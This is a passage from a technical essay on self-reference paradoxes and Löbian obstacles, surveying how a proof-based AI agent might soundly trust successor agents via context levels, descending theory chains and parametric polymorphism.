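3. So D → ¬D, and therefore ¬D.
4. Lines 1 to 3 derive ¬D from E, and the agent knows E. So Know(¬D).
5. Know(¬D) → D, by the definition of D.
6. So D, which contradicts line 3.

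In 1963 Montague extended the result to necessity and to idealized knowledge in general.

In *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox*, Poggiolesi (2008) argues that we should give up the assumption that the agent knows E. Giving up E itself would mean that someone can know a falsehood. Giving up the assumption about derivability would not help, because Charles Cross has derived the paradox without it. These two assumptions also only describe knowledge in general, whereas the assumption that the agent knows E credits the agent with a particular piece of knowledge.

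### Thomason's version for belief

Beliefs can be false, so an agent's beliefs need not satisfy E. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that an agent gets into trouble merely by believing that its beliefs are true. Let Bel(A) be the claim that the agent believes A, and suppose that:

- The agent believes basic arithmetic and everything that follows from its beliefs.
- If the agent believes A, it believes Bel(A).
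- For every sentence A, the agent believes Bel(A) → A.

This time, let D be equivalent to Bel(¬D).

1. The agent believes D → Bel(¬D), by arithmetic.
2. It believes Bel(¬D) → ¬D, because it trusts its own beliefs.
3. So it believes ¬D.
4. So it believes Bel(¬D), because it is aware of its own beliefs.
5. It believes Bel(¬D) → D, by arithmetic.
6. So it believes D.

The agent now believes a contradiction, and therefore everything, including that 3 and 5 is a good setting. We can describe such an agent without contradicting ourselves, because the argument doesn't require its beliefs to be true. In the Knower paradox, by contrast, the contradiction is in our own theory.

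Thomason's agent closely resembles an agent that asserts its own soundness. Suppose an agent believes exactly what a theory T proves, so that Bel(A) is □A. Its awareness of its beliefs is then the first derivability condition, and its trust in them is a reflection principle for T inside T. Löb's theorem gives a stronger result: an agent that trusts itself about even a single sentence A is already committed to A. Replacing "true" with "believes" therefore leads back to the original obstacle.

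Montague and Thomason took their results as a reason to treat "the agent believes that" as an operator. Like "not", an operator attaches to a sentence without naming it, so the diagonal lemma does not apply. In the chapter *Doxic paradoxes without self-reference* of his 1992 book *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, Robert Koons reports that Nicholas Asher, Hans Kamp and Donald Perlis have shown that this change is not enough to block the paradoxes. It also would not help a parent that reads its successor's code, since the parent can still refer to the successor's proofs by their Gödel numbers.

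### Anderson's levels of knowledge

In 1983 C. Anthony Anderson proposed dividing knowledge into levels. In his argument, as Poggiolesi retells it, a program could list the sentences that a person called James knows. Adding these sentences to Robinson arithmetic (roughly Peano arithmetic without induction) gives a sound theory, because everything James knows is true. The theory therefore does not prove its own Gödel sentence G, so James does not know G. But this reasoning shows that G is true, and James could follow it. He would then know G in a way that goes beyond the original list.

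Anderson therefore uses a series of predicates, Know₀, Know₁, Know₂, … As de Vos and colleagues present it, an agent knows at level 0 whatever Robinson arithmetic proves. The theory for level 1 adds Know₀(A) → A for every sentence A, and an agent knows at level 1 whatever this larger theory proves. The theory for level 2 adds Know₁(A) → A, and so on. An agent at level 1 therefore knows that its level 0 knowledge is true, but an agent at level 0 does not.

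This blocks the Knower paradox at line 6. If D is about Know₀, the agent knows E only at level 1, so line 4 becomes Know₁(¬D). Line 5 is still Know₀(¬D) → D, so D no longer follows from lines 4 and 5.

Poggiolesi objects that James's story switches between two notions of proof. James's original knowledge comes from proofs in a fixed formal theory, but he learns G by reflecting that the theory's methods are sound, which is not a proof in that theory. De Vos and colleagues find the switch harmless. They compare the levels to the theories formed by adding one consistency statement after another to Peano arithmetic. But they doubt that two notions of proof can justify infinitely many levels.

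The objection matters in practice to a designer. People who use a method of proof may be committed to its soundness even if they have never said so, but a machine that searches for proofs in Robinson arithmetic will move to level 1 only if someone programs it to. James also moves up as time passes, which is the wrong direction for a parent, as it was with C-REF.

### Burge and Koons on belief and rational choice

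Tyler Burge discussed a paradox of belief in 1978 and 1984. Holliday and Pacuit state it with the sentence "Ann does not believe this sentence is true." Suppose Ann is consistent and always knows what she does and does not believe. If she believes the sentence, she also believes that she believes it, so she believes the sentence is false. If she does not believe it, she notices this, sees that the sentence is correct, and believes it. A contextual treatment like Burge's account of truth separates the two stages. Ann does not believe the sentence at level i, and when she reflects on this, she accepts it at a higher level k.

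An agent that believes only what T proves does not need this solution. For such an agent, Ann's sentence is Gödel's sentence G. If T is consistent, it does not prove G, but the agent cannot come to believe this. If T proved that some sentence was unprovable in T, it would also prove its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do. The agent therefore cannot carry out the second half of Ann's reasoning.

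Koons builds on Burge, Parsons, Gaifman, and Barwise and Etchemendy to address paradoxes about rational agents. In the *Introduction* to his book, he adapts an example from Gaifman. Rowena offers Columna a choice between an empty box and a box that contains 100 dollars. She also promises a bonus of 1,000 dollars if Columna's choice is irrational. It is common knowledge between them that both are ideal reasoners and that Rowena always keeps her promises.

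Taking the empty box is irrational if and only if it is not irrational. If it is irrational, it earns Columna 1,000 dollars, 900 more than the other box would, so it is rational. If it is not irrational, it earns nothing, while the other box would earn at least 100 dollars, so it is irrational.

Koons's preferred solution, which he developed in his dissertation, *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987), assigns each use of "true" to a level that depends on context. If we do the same for "irrational", we can reason about the boxes as follows:

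1. Rowena's promise covers choices that are irrational at level 0.
2. Whether taking the empty box is irrational at level 0 depends on itself, so nothing makes it irrational at that level.
3. So Rowena owes no bonus for taking the empty box.
4. So the empty box earns nothing, and the other box earns at least 100 dollars.
5. So taking the empty box is irrational at level 1.

Line 5 does not bring back the bonus, because the promise does not cover level 1. Columna should take the 100 dollars. If the promise had been about level 5, the same reasoning at level 6 would show that Columna should still take the money.

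Gaifman later took a different approach in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), which proposes a principle that rules out this kind of circular reasoning. He argues for the principle on grounds of coherence and uses the paradoxes only to illustrate what happens without it. This makes it easier to defend against Gauker's complaint about solutions whose only merit is preventing a contradiction.

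The levels help Columna because Rowena's promise depends on what "irrational" means. They would not help with the self-defeating program from *The Self-Improvement Problem*, because that program responds to the approval itself.

Koons finds a similar loop in a game that Reinhard Selten called the chain-store paradox. Suppose a store has branches in 20 towns and faces a new rival in each town in turn. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market. In the last town it has no later rivals to frighten, so it should share. Rivals can work this out, so a price war in town 19 would frighten nobody, and the same argument extends back to the first town. Yet starting a few price wars early seems a sensible way to build a reputation. If rivals take a price war as a sign that the store does not simply maximize profit, it deters them. But then a store that does maximize profit would start one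 too, and a price war would no longer show which kind of store it is.

In *Doxic paradoxes and reputation effects in iterated games*, Koons grants that players can avoid the paradox by holding probabilistic beliefs and choosing at random with suitable odds, but argues that this is not satisfactory in general. Li, Koons and Zhang (2009), in *From the Logical Point of View*, add that a solution should cover players whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and offer such a solution based on Barwise and Etchemendy's situations. An agent that acts only on proof resembles these players.

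### Trust between agents at the same level

Suppose a parent and its successor both form beliefs at level 3. To trust the successor, the parent would have to believe Bel₃(A) → A for every sentence A. If we write a subscript 3 on every "Bel" in Thomason's argument, each line still follows from the ones before, and the parent ends up believing everything. Levels block these paradoxes only when two lines of the argument have different indices.

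The designer could instead try to drop another of Thomason's conditions. For example, an agent unaware of its own beliefs would not reach line 4. But the first derivability condition guarantees this kind of awareness for any agent that reasons by proof.

Giving each agent its own belief predicate does not help either. If both agents use the same theory, the parent can prove that the two predicates apply to the same sentences. If they use different theories, they still cannot each prove the other's theory consistent. Suppose that the parent's theory is P, the successor's is S, and each proves that the other is consistent. Then P can prove the following:

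1. S proves that P is consistent, which P can confirm by checking the proof.
2. If P were inconsistent, S could show this by a finite calculation.
3. S would then prove both that P is consistent and that it is not, so S would be inconsistent.
4. But S is consistent.
5. So P is consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, P is inconsistent, and by the same argument so is S.

Game theorists routinely make a similar assumption about players, that they all believe they are all rational, all believe that they all believe this, and so on. Koons (1989) defines such mutual belief and points out that the theory of knowledge it requires is subject to the Knower paradox. He argues that this is not a defect in the definition. For two machines that rely on proof, however, the paradox means that at most one can prove the other's theory consistent.

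### Égré's reading of knowledge as provability

*The Knower Paradox in the Light of Provability Interpretations of Modal Logic* (Égré 2005) treats knowledge as provability in a formal theory, a reading that explains why levels are needed. If "the agent knows A" means that Peano arithmetic proves A, then E is true, because Peano arithmetic is sound. But by Löb's theorem, the agent knows E only if it also knows ¬D. This gives a reason to reject the assumption that the agent always knows such conditionals, whether or not the assumption leads to a paradox.

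Égré finds the same separation in a system by Robert Solovay, which includes every instance of □A → A but does not allow the step to □(□A → A). He thinks Anderson's hierarchy generalizes this separation to every finite level. Poggiolesi replies that the first theory in Anderson's hierarchy is not equivalent to the corresponding extension of Peano arithmetic. De Vos and colleagues think Égré meant only that the two are analogous.

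They also point out that a statement can be provable without being known. Catalan's conjecture, that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers, was presumably provable in Peano arithmetic all along, but nobody knew it to be true until 2002. This distinction matters less for a parent, which needs to reason about everything its successor's program could prove.

Égré discusses another system, which Brian Skyrms published in 1978, that seems to offer the self-trust a parent wants. For every sentence A in its language, the system contains "if 'A' is provable, then A" and the claim that this conditional is provable. It is consistent because it refers to sentences by quoting them, and a quoted sentence always belongs to a lower language than the sentence quoting it, so no sentence can be about its own provability in this sense. De Vos and colleagues object that the system also excludes harmless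 sentences, such as one equivalent to the claim that it is unprovable.

A parent would have a more basic problem with Skyrms's system. We can replace "'A' is provable" with plain A throughout any proof in the system, and the proof still works. The word "provable" therefore implies nothing about what any program will do. When the parent reads its successor's code, it learns that the successor will write 3 and 5 only if the successor's program finds a certain string of symbols. To use Skyrms's principle, the parent needs the further axiom that if the program finds a proof of A, then "A" is provable.

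Anderson's theories have the same gap. Under their axioms, whatever an agent knows at a given level is true, but the agent need not know everything its program proves. The axioms would hold even if the agent knew nothing, so they add no new theorems of arithmetic. A designer could fill the gap by adding "if the successor's theory proves A, then Know₀(A)." Together with Know₀(A) → A, this gives a reflection principle for the successor's theory, so Anderson's levels would have the same limits as C-REF.

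## Making the chain of trust endless

C-REF and Anderson's levels both give each successor a lower index than its parent, so the chain stops at 0. A designer could number the theories in the opposite direction. If theory 0 contains a reflection principle for theory 1, theory 1 contains one for theory 2, and so on, no agent is ever the last.

### A descending sequence

Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on each consist of Peano arithmetic plus a reflection principle for the next theory in the list. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though the definition looks circular, with each theory defined using the next and no starting point.

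Unfortunately, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "at least one of the theories Dₙ is consistent."

1. Each Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent, so each Dₙ proves E.
2. Peano arithmetic can verify line 1 for all n at once, because the definition has the same form for every n.
3. Now reason in Peano arithmetic plus E. By E, some Dₖ is consistent. By line 2, Dₖ proves E, and it contains Peano arithmetic. So Peano arithmetic plus E is consistent.
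4. Peano arithmetic plus E has just proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent.
5. Every Dₙ contains Peano arithmetic and proves E, so every Dₙ is inconsistent.

The argument depends on line 2. Gaifman asked whether a program could list a descending sequence of consistent theories. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found that it can, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) recount in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. The theories can even be sound, with each one proving the next consistent. But Peano arithmetic can't prove, in a single statement about the whole sequence, that every theory proves the next one consistent. An endless chain therefore needs steps that we can check one at a time but not all together.

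### Herreshoff's condition

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to build such links, and his 2013 paper with Yudkowsky presents it. Let the condition at n be that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The theory Hₙ consists of Peano arithmetic plus, for each sentence A, the axiom that if the condition holds at n and Hₙ₊₁ proves A, then A.

If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds at every number. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular n by a finite calculation, so each Hₙ proves the whole reflection principle for Hₙ₊₁. But to prove it for all n, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that ZFC is consistent. It cannot do this, so the step in line 2 fails.

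To see why the new theories are consistent, suppose for a moment that ZFC is inconsistent and that 3 is the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The condition fails at 3, so H₃ adds nothing to Peano arithmetic. The theories from H₀ to H₃ then form a finite chain like the one for C-REF, and all of them are consistent. The same holds for any other smallest number. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

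1. ZFC can carry out the argument just given. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent.
2. Equivalently, ZFC proves that if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
3. Suppose that H₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can confirm this by a finite calculation, so by line 2 it proves its own consistency, and is therefore inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, H₀ is consistent too.
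5. H₀ proves that H₁ is consistent. A consistent theory never proves a false claim of this type, so H₁ is consistent, and likewise H₂ and all the others.

However, the theories are not sound, because each of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let Z be the sentence "ZFC is consistent," and add Z to every theory in the sequence. Z implies the condition at every n, so Hₙ plus Z proves that if Hₙ₊₁ refuted Z, then Z would be false. Since Z is an axiom, Hₙ plus Z also proves that Hₙ₊₁ does not refute Z, which means that Hₙ₊₁ plus Z is consistent. Peano arithmetic can verify this for all n at once, so every Hₙ plus Z is inconsistent, for the same reason that the naive sequence failed. Every Hₙ therefore proves that Z is false.

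Each Hₙ therefore proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, but also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not. The Friedman–Sheard theory of truth has the same defect, and Glanzberg gives it as an example of a consistent theory that we should not endorse.

The defect does no harm in the register task, where consistency is enough to rule out 3 and 5. It does matter for the button, because each agent can use its reflection principle to prove that a later agent will press, so all of them wait forever. The agents' false theorem about ZFC, that the condition fails somewhere, helps to explain the mistake. It implies that the chain eventually reaches an agent with no reflection principle. The agent in context 0 of the finite chain had none and pressed the button, but this chain has no such agent.

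### Reflection without a starting point

Albert Visser had built a sequence like Herreshoff's 25 years earlier, and Łełyk and Walsh's version of his proof uses almost the same condition. In *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, Visser (1988) contrasts it with the more familiar ascending hierarchies, which develop through "continuing reflection in idealised time." Descending ones "rest on presumption," because each theory includes a claim to know that the next is reliable, and none has independent support.

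The contexts in the Parsons–Glanzberg theory form an ascending hierarchy, in which reflection on a smaller context justifies each step. A descending sequence has the same indices but lacks this justification. It is more like the endless chain on which Gaifman's procedure fails, where each agent writes, "What my successor writes is true."

Indexing "true" in the descending direction leads to the same trouble. Suppose that trueₙ obeys the truth schema for sentences that mention only truth predicates with indices above n. Let Yₙ be the sentence "for every m greater than n, Yₘ is not trueₘ." This is a version of a paradox due to Stephen Yablo, and we can reason about it as follows:

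1. Suppose Yₙ. Then Yₙ₊₁ is not trueₙ₊₁, and neither is any later sentence true at its own index.
2. The second half of line 1 is what Yₙ₊₁ states. So Yₙ₊₁ holds, and by the truth schema it is trueₙ₊₁, which contradicts the first half.
3. So Yₙ is false, and by the schema it is not trueₙ.

If the theory could prove line 3 for all n in one statement, Y₀ would follow, which would be a contradiction. If it has the truth schema only for each index separately, these sentences produce no contradiction, because a single proof uses only finitely many indices. But since Y₀ is false, the theory proves that some Yₘ is trueₘ, while also proving for each particular m that Yₘ is not trueₘ. Reversing the order of the contexts therefore reproduces the defect in Herreshoff's theories.

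### Endless chains of sound theories

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found that a chain can be endless and sound if each theory trusts the next a little less. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* keeps Herreshoff's condition but replaces the reflection principle with a statement of consistency. Fₙ is Peano arithmetic plus "if the condition holds at n, then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent." Almost the same proof shows that all these theories are consistent, so the added axioms are true and the theories are sound. The argument by which Hₙ refuted Z no longer works, because it has to infer "ZFC is inconsistent" from "the next theory proves that ZFC is inconsistent," and the next theory's consistency does not justify this step.

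An agent that uses Fₙ can trust its successor about any claim that a finite calculation could refute. This covers the registers. Fallenstein points out that it also covers a goal such as "do not destroy the world," if a finite calculation can settle whether the world has been destroyed by any given time.

Each theory in this sequence is still weaker than the one before, since Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, while Fₙ₊₁ does not prove its own consistency. Fallenstein replies that the loss eventually becomes unimportant by one standard measure. Logicians rate a theory's strength by an ordinal, and the ordinals never rise along the chain. Since ordinals cannot keep falling forever, all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal.

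A chain can support somewhat more trust than this. A theory is *1-consistent* if, whenever it proves that there is a number with some property that a finite calculation can check, such a number exists. "Someone will press the button" is a claim of this kind. Łełyk and Walsh report that a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 1-consistent. No program can list such a sequence for *2-consistency*, the next stronger kind of soundness. They show that some sequences do exist if we allow more complicated definitions, but these are of little use to a designer because the agents have to compute which theory to give their successors.

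The result about 1-consistency seems to conflict with the procrastination paradox. Łełyk and Walsh do not discuss agents, but suppose that each agent searches for a proof that a later agent will press the button, up to a time limit that its theory can prove to be finite, and presses the button itself if it finds none. Every theory in the sequence proves that a later agent will press. Because the theories are 1-consistent, these claims are all true, so infinitely many agents press. The chain avoids the paradox only because each of these agents runs out of time before finding the proof that would have let it wait.

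### One theory for the whole chain

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* gives every agent the same theory. In programming, the term describes code that works unchanged for many types of data. Here, one theory works unchanged for every value of a number κ. The theory Tκ is Peano arithmetic with κ as an extra constant, plus this axiom for each formula A:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

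This is a reflection principle for Tκ inside Tκ, weakened so that κ drops by one at each act of trust. We can prove by induction that every theorem of Tκ is true, whichever whole number κ stands for:

1. Suppose that κ is 0. The new axioms then hold trivially, since they apply only if κ > 0. The other axioms belong to Peano arithmetic. So all the axioms are true, and so are all the theorems.
2. Suppose that all theorems are true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. Each new axiom claims that if Tκ proves A(κ), then A(n) is true. This is just what we supposed. So the axioms are true, and again so are the theorems.

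Löb's theorem still applies to Tκ. Since "3 × 5 = 12" does not contain κ, Tκ proves that if κ > 0 and Tκ proves 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12. If Tκ could also prove κ > 0, it would satisfy the assumption of Löb's theorem and prove 3 × 5 = 12. But its theorems are all true when κ is 0, so it never proves κ > 0.

To benefit from this principle, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ. Suppose the register task recurs at every time step. An agent at time t acts only if it has a proof in Tκ that nobody will write a bad setting from time t through time t + κ. Without such a proof, it shuts down and leaves the registers alone for good. At time 0, the parent considers building a successor with the same program:

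1. The parent itself writes nothing at time 0. If κ is 0, this is all it has to show.
2. If κ > 0, the successor either shuts down, which is safe, or has a proof that there will be no bad setting from time 1 through time 1 + κ.
3. By the reflection principle, the parent can rely on this claim with κ − 1 in place of κ. So there will be no bad setting from time 1 through time 1 + (κ − 1), which is time κ.
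4. So there will be no bad setting from time 0 through time κ.

If κ is 3, for example, the successor vouches for everything up to time 4. The parent can count on this only up to time 3, but at time 0 it needs nothing beyond time 3. The successor starts one step later, which makes up for the step the parent loses by trusting it. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, so the chain never has to end.

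κ is an odd way to describe what an agent believes. The agent treats κ as a definite number but cannot rule out that it is 0, in which case the agent has no assurance that its own theory is consistent. This does not affect its decisions, because if κ is 0, only the present step counts. But the designer presumably wants the agents to behave well at every step. Someone outside the system can interpret each theorem under every possible value of κ and conclude that no agent ever writes a bad setting, which the agents themselves cannot do.

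### Is κ a context index?

Burge and Parsons needed a way to state general principles without choosing an index. One such principle is that no sentence is true together with its negation, which should hold for every sense of "true." On Burge's account, someone who states this principle uses "true" *schematically*, putting forward a pattern and accepting its instances for whichever index we fill in. Parsons calls such statements *systematically ambiguous*, meaning that they have a different reading in each context and the speaker stands by all of them. Neither device requires a single sentence that quantifies over every context.

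Tκ is also general only in a schematic sense, meaning that each theorem holds for every value of κ, but the agent cannot turn it into a statement about all values. For example, Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent." If the agent could infer that this holds for every number in place of κ, it could substitute 1 for κ and conclude that Tκ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Tκ would then be inconsistent.

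But unlike a schematic index, κ is part of the agent's language, so the agent can write "if κ > 0" and compare κ with κ − 1 in one sentence. Someone who uses "true" schematically makes no claim about how one reading relates to the next.

The comparison with contexts is closest when the parent trusts its successor. Both prove the same formula about κ, each counting from its own time, and the parent reads its successor's κ as one less than its own. Contextual theories treat two utterances of the Liar similarly. This comparison does not appear in the literature on κ, and it has limits. Tκ needs no truth predicate, and nothing like the Liar triggers the change in κ. The change also has a better justification than Gauker found for a shift of context, because the induction shows that the claim with the lower κ is true.

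If S₀ is Peano arithmetic and we leave out the vocabulary of truth, we can also translate between κ and the contexts of the register chain. If Sₙ proves a sentence, Tκ proves it on the assumption that κ is at least n. So Tκ combines all the finite chains in one theory and leaves their length open. It resembles a theory for an agent that does not know its own context.

This limits the mathematics that Tκ can prove. If Tκ proves a sentence that does not mention κ, it must also be able to prove that sentence assuming κ is 0, in which case its extra axioms add nothing. Peano arithmetic alone therefore proves the sentence too. If the principle is stated in a form that covers all numbers at once, an agent that uses Tκ can prove that Goodstein's theorem holds if κ > 0, but it can never prove the theorem without that condition.

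### Choosing a deadline later

If κ is a whole number, an agent can reason about goals with a deadline, such as "press the button by time κ." Some goals have no deadline at the start but let the agent set one later. For these, κ can be an infinite ordinal.

Suppose every agent has a counter, and an agent that waits must give its successor a counter with a lower value. An agent whose counter is 0 has to press the button. If the counter starts at 100, the latest possible press is fixed from the beginning. If it starts at ω, the first agent to wait can choose any whole number for its successor, perhaps after learning more about the task.

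Subtracting 1 from κ no longer works, because no ordinal comes immediately before ω. Instead, the reflection principle lets the agent replace κ with any smaller ordinal, and an induction over the ordinals shows that this is sound. An agent with counter β waits only if it can prove "if β ≤ κ, a later agent will press the button." Its successor has a smaller counter, β′, and either presses the button or has proved the same claim about β′. If β ≤ κ, then β′ is less than κ, so the agent may replace κ with β′ in the successor's claim. The claim's condition becomes β′ ≤ β′, which is always true, so a later agent will press the button.

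A counter that keeps falling must reach 0, so the agents cannot put off the press forever. This argument does not work for the original goal, which was to press the button some day with no counter.

### A version in a theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a close relative of this method, called *model polymorphism*, in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They first needed a reflection principle for HOL, which cannot prove its own consistency. To get one, they assumed that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists, which is a set size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations, such as forming the set of all subsets. This assumption provides enough sets to build a model of HOL inside HOL. Kumar and others had already proved that everything provable in the inner copy of HOL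 is true in every model of that copy. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds a model in which the inner copy of a sentence means the same as the original, so if the inner copy is provable, the original holds.

The principle works only once, because proofs in the inner copy cannot use the assumption about the large cardinal. To repeat it, Fallenstein and Kumar assume a series of such cardinals, each larger than the last. Let Large(t) be the assumption that there are t of them. If the inner copy proves A from Large(t), then A follows from Large(t + 1).

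They illustrate this with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only after receiving a proof that, for every t, Large(t) implies Safe(t, v). To show that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates, we need to show that whatever it installs is safe for t updates. The reflection principle gives us this if we assume Large(t + 1). Trusting the proof requires one more cardinal, but the new version needs to be safe for one fewer update. The claim about the original system therefore has the same form as the claim about its replacement, and the new version can use the same test for its own updates.

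Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that they still have to assume Large(t + 1) for every t. The system cannot prove this assumption, so the designer has to supply it, just as someone outside Tκ has to supply the view that its theorems hold for every value of κ. The assumption follows from a stronger one about a *Mahlo cardinal*, which they say is not uncommon in set theory.

They also describe an older proof assistant, Nuprl, which attaches an explicit level to each use of reflection. Each use may rely only on proofs that use reflection at lower levels. These levels resemble the context indices in C-REF, and a chain of agents built on them would run out of levels in the same way.

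MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says part of the motivation was to find engineering problems that theory alone might miss. The most important problem came from HOL's own type system, which lets one formula cover many types. For instance, mentioning the type that serves as the universe of sets in a sentence causes the software to add the assumption that this type is smaller than itself. The automation for building the model took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script, and did not include an agent. MIRI gave toy models of agents as the next goal, and Fallenstein and Kumar left a working self-modifying system to future work.

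### Results on the five tests

| Test | Herreshoff's theories | Fallenstein's sound theories | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless tiling | Endless, but each theory is weaker than the last | Endless, but each theory is weaker than the last | Passes |
| From each to all | Accepts the general claim one theory earlier in the chain | The same, for claims that a finite calculation could refute | Only on the condition that κ > 0 |
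| Own program | Fails | Fails | Passes, for goals stated in terms of κ |
| Outside provers | Passes | Passes, for claims that a finite calculation could refute | Passes, but κ drops by one |
| Procrastination | Fails: every agent waits | Passes | Passes |

The failures on the third test are milder than with C-REF. An agent that uses F₅ cannot approve an exact copy of itself, but it can approve a copy that differs only in using F₆. Since there is always a next number, it can install a faster multiplication routine any number of times.

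Under parametric polymorphism, an agent with the button must press it immediately if its goal is for the button to be pressed by time κ. It could wait only if it had proved that a later agent would press the button by time κ, and no such proof exists because κ might be 0.

The test on outside provers shows a difference between a successor and a server. Suppose that at time 0 a server running Tκ reports that it has proved there will be no bad setting through time κ. The agent can rely on this only through time κ − 1, one step short of what it needs. The agent would lose a step with a successor too, but the guarantee from a successor that acts at time 1 covers one more step, which makes up for the loss. A server that reasons about the same period as the agent doesn't cover that extra step, so the agent still has to ask for the proof itself.

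## Speaking about all contexts at once

With C-REF, a parent approves successors one theory at a time. A designer might prefer a single statement that every successor reasons soundly in whatever context it uses.

The designer should write, "For every context c, everything S_c proves is true in some larger context." Ending the sentence with "true in c" would make it false, because S_c proves the Liar for c, which is true only in a larger context. But the correct version is also problematic in contextual theories of truth, because it uses the phrase "for every context."

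### The Superliar

Let W be the sentence "W expresses no true proposition in any context." Charles Parsons discussed this sentence in 1974 and called it the *Superliar*. The argument about it uses CTS, which implies that a sentence holds if it expresses a true proposition, and C-NEC, which lets us call a sentence true in a larger context once we have proved it:

1. Suppose that W expresses a true proposition in some context c.
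2. Then W holds, by CTS. So W expresses no true proposition in any context, including c.
3. Lines 1 and 2 contradict each other, so W expresses no true proposition in any context.
4. Line 3 is W itself, which we have now proved.
5. So W expresses a true proposition in some larger context, by C-NEC.

Line 5 contradicts line 3. Moving to a larger context removed the contradiction for the ordinary Liar, which was only about c, but it doesn't remove this one because W is also about the larger context.

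Murzi and Rossi give the usual contextualist reply, that no quantifier ranges over absolutely every context. When someone in c speaks of "any context", the phrase covers only the contexts available in c. The context in line 5 lies outside that range, so lines 3 and 5 are compatible.

Their principle C-DER has a similar effect. It allows a theorem of S_c to mention only contexts that c extends. If a sentence about absolutely every context counts as mentioning them all, then S_c cannot prove W as long as some context is larger than c. This blocks the Superliar, but for the same reason S_c cannot prove the designer's general statement about successors.

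This limit differs from the way we usually narrow words like "everyone". In Glanzberg's example, "At the department meeting today, everyone complained about the Governor," the word "everyone" leaves out the Governor, although the speaker can still talk about the Governor. Glanzberg calls the widest range available in a context its *background domain*. A speaker can always widen "everyone" to cover the whole background domain, but can go beyond it only by moving to another context. *Unrestricted quantification and extraordinary context dependence?* (2021) reconsiders whether ordinary language contains this kind of context dependence, and finds the answer unclear. A designer can set this question aside, because the designer determines what an agent's contexts are.

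### Contexts with numbers

The reply may puzzle a designer who has numbered the contexts 0, 1, 2 and so on, since arithmetic can quantify over every number. Suppose W is "for every n, W expresses no true proposition in context n." By C-DER, an agent can prove W only in a context that extends all the numbered ones. The designer could add such a context, ω, whose theory states CTS for all n at once. An agent there can prove W, and W is then true in context ω + 1. This causes no contradiction, because n stands only for whole numbers.

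For the registers, the designer can state the general claim without the word "true": "for every n, and for all a and b, if S_n proves Good(a, b), then Good(a, b)." If a program lists the axioms of each S_n, this is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, and even an agent in context 0 can write it down without running into the Superliar. But no agent in a numbered context can prove the claim, and so none can use it, because it implies that every S_n is consistent, including the agent's own theory.

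Numbering also leaves out some trustworthy successors. Given any program that lists sound theories, we can combine those theories into one and add the statement that the combined theory is consistent. The resulting theory is sound but can't be on the list, because the combined theory would then already include the statement of its own consistency and would be inconsistent. This conclusion resembles the contextualist view that every range of contexts leaves out a larger one, but the argument for it depends only on facts about proof.

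### Juhl's least context

Juhl (1997), in *A Context-Sensitive Liar*, tried to get around the contextualist reply with a sentence about only some contexts. Juhl's target was Burge's theory, but Murzi and Rossi adapt the argument to their own. The argument assumes that contexts are ordered so that every non-empty collection of them has a least member, as the natural numbers are. For any sentence A, let f(A) be the least context in which A expresses a true proposition, or a context chosen by convention if there is none. Let J be the sentence "J expresses no true proposition in any context up to and including f(J)."

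1. Suppose that J expresses a true proposition in some context. Then it does so in f(J), which is the least such context. But if J is true there, then J expresses no true proposition in f(J), which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose instead that J expresses no true proposition in any context. Then it expresses none in the contexts up to f(J). This is J itself, so J is true in the next context after f(J), which is again a contradiction.

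Murzi and Rossi answer that J is about all contexts after all, because finding f(J) requires searching every one of them. If the search is limited, J behaves like the ordinary Liar. For example, suppose f searches only contexts 0 to 9 and returns 9 if it finds nothing. An agent in context 9 can prove J, and J is true in context 10, which the search did not cover.

This is a good answer to Juhl, but it creates a problem for the designer. An agent might want to find the smallest context in which someone can endorse a given conclusion, so that it can send the conclusion to the right checker. It can search only within a fixed range of contexts, and if the search fails, a context outside that range might still work.

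### Leonard's objection to Burge

Burge anticipated the Superliar and replied, "Our theory is a theory of 'true', not 'true at a level'." On this view, a subscript on "true" shows how context has fixed the word's meaning. The subscript is not part of what the speaker says, so the speaker cannot replace it with "any".

Leonard objects that people can state the Superliar without mentioning levels. The visitor who wrote on the board in room 399 could have written that no sentence on that board "will ever be true", or that the sentence there is not true "no matter how you look at it." If such a sentence is true at no level, it is correct, and Burge's theory makes it true at a higher level. If it is true at some level, it should be false there, because it says that it is true at no level. Leonard argues that Burge's theory has to account for these ordinary English sentences, because Burge wanted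 to explain the ordinary notion of truth.

Burge could reply that "no matter how you look at it" has a limited range, as "everyone" usually does. This would prevent the contradiction, but Burge would then rely on the claim that no phrase covers every level, and no longer on the claim that levels are mere labels.

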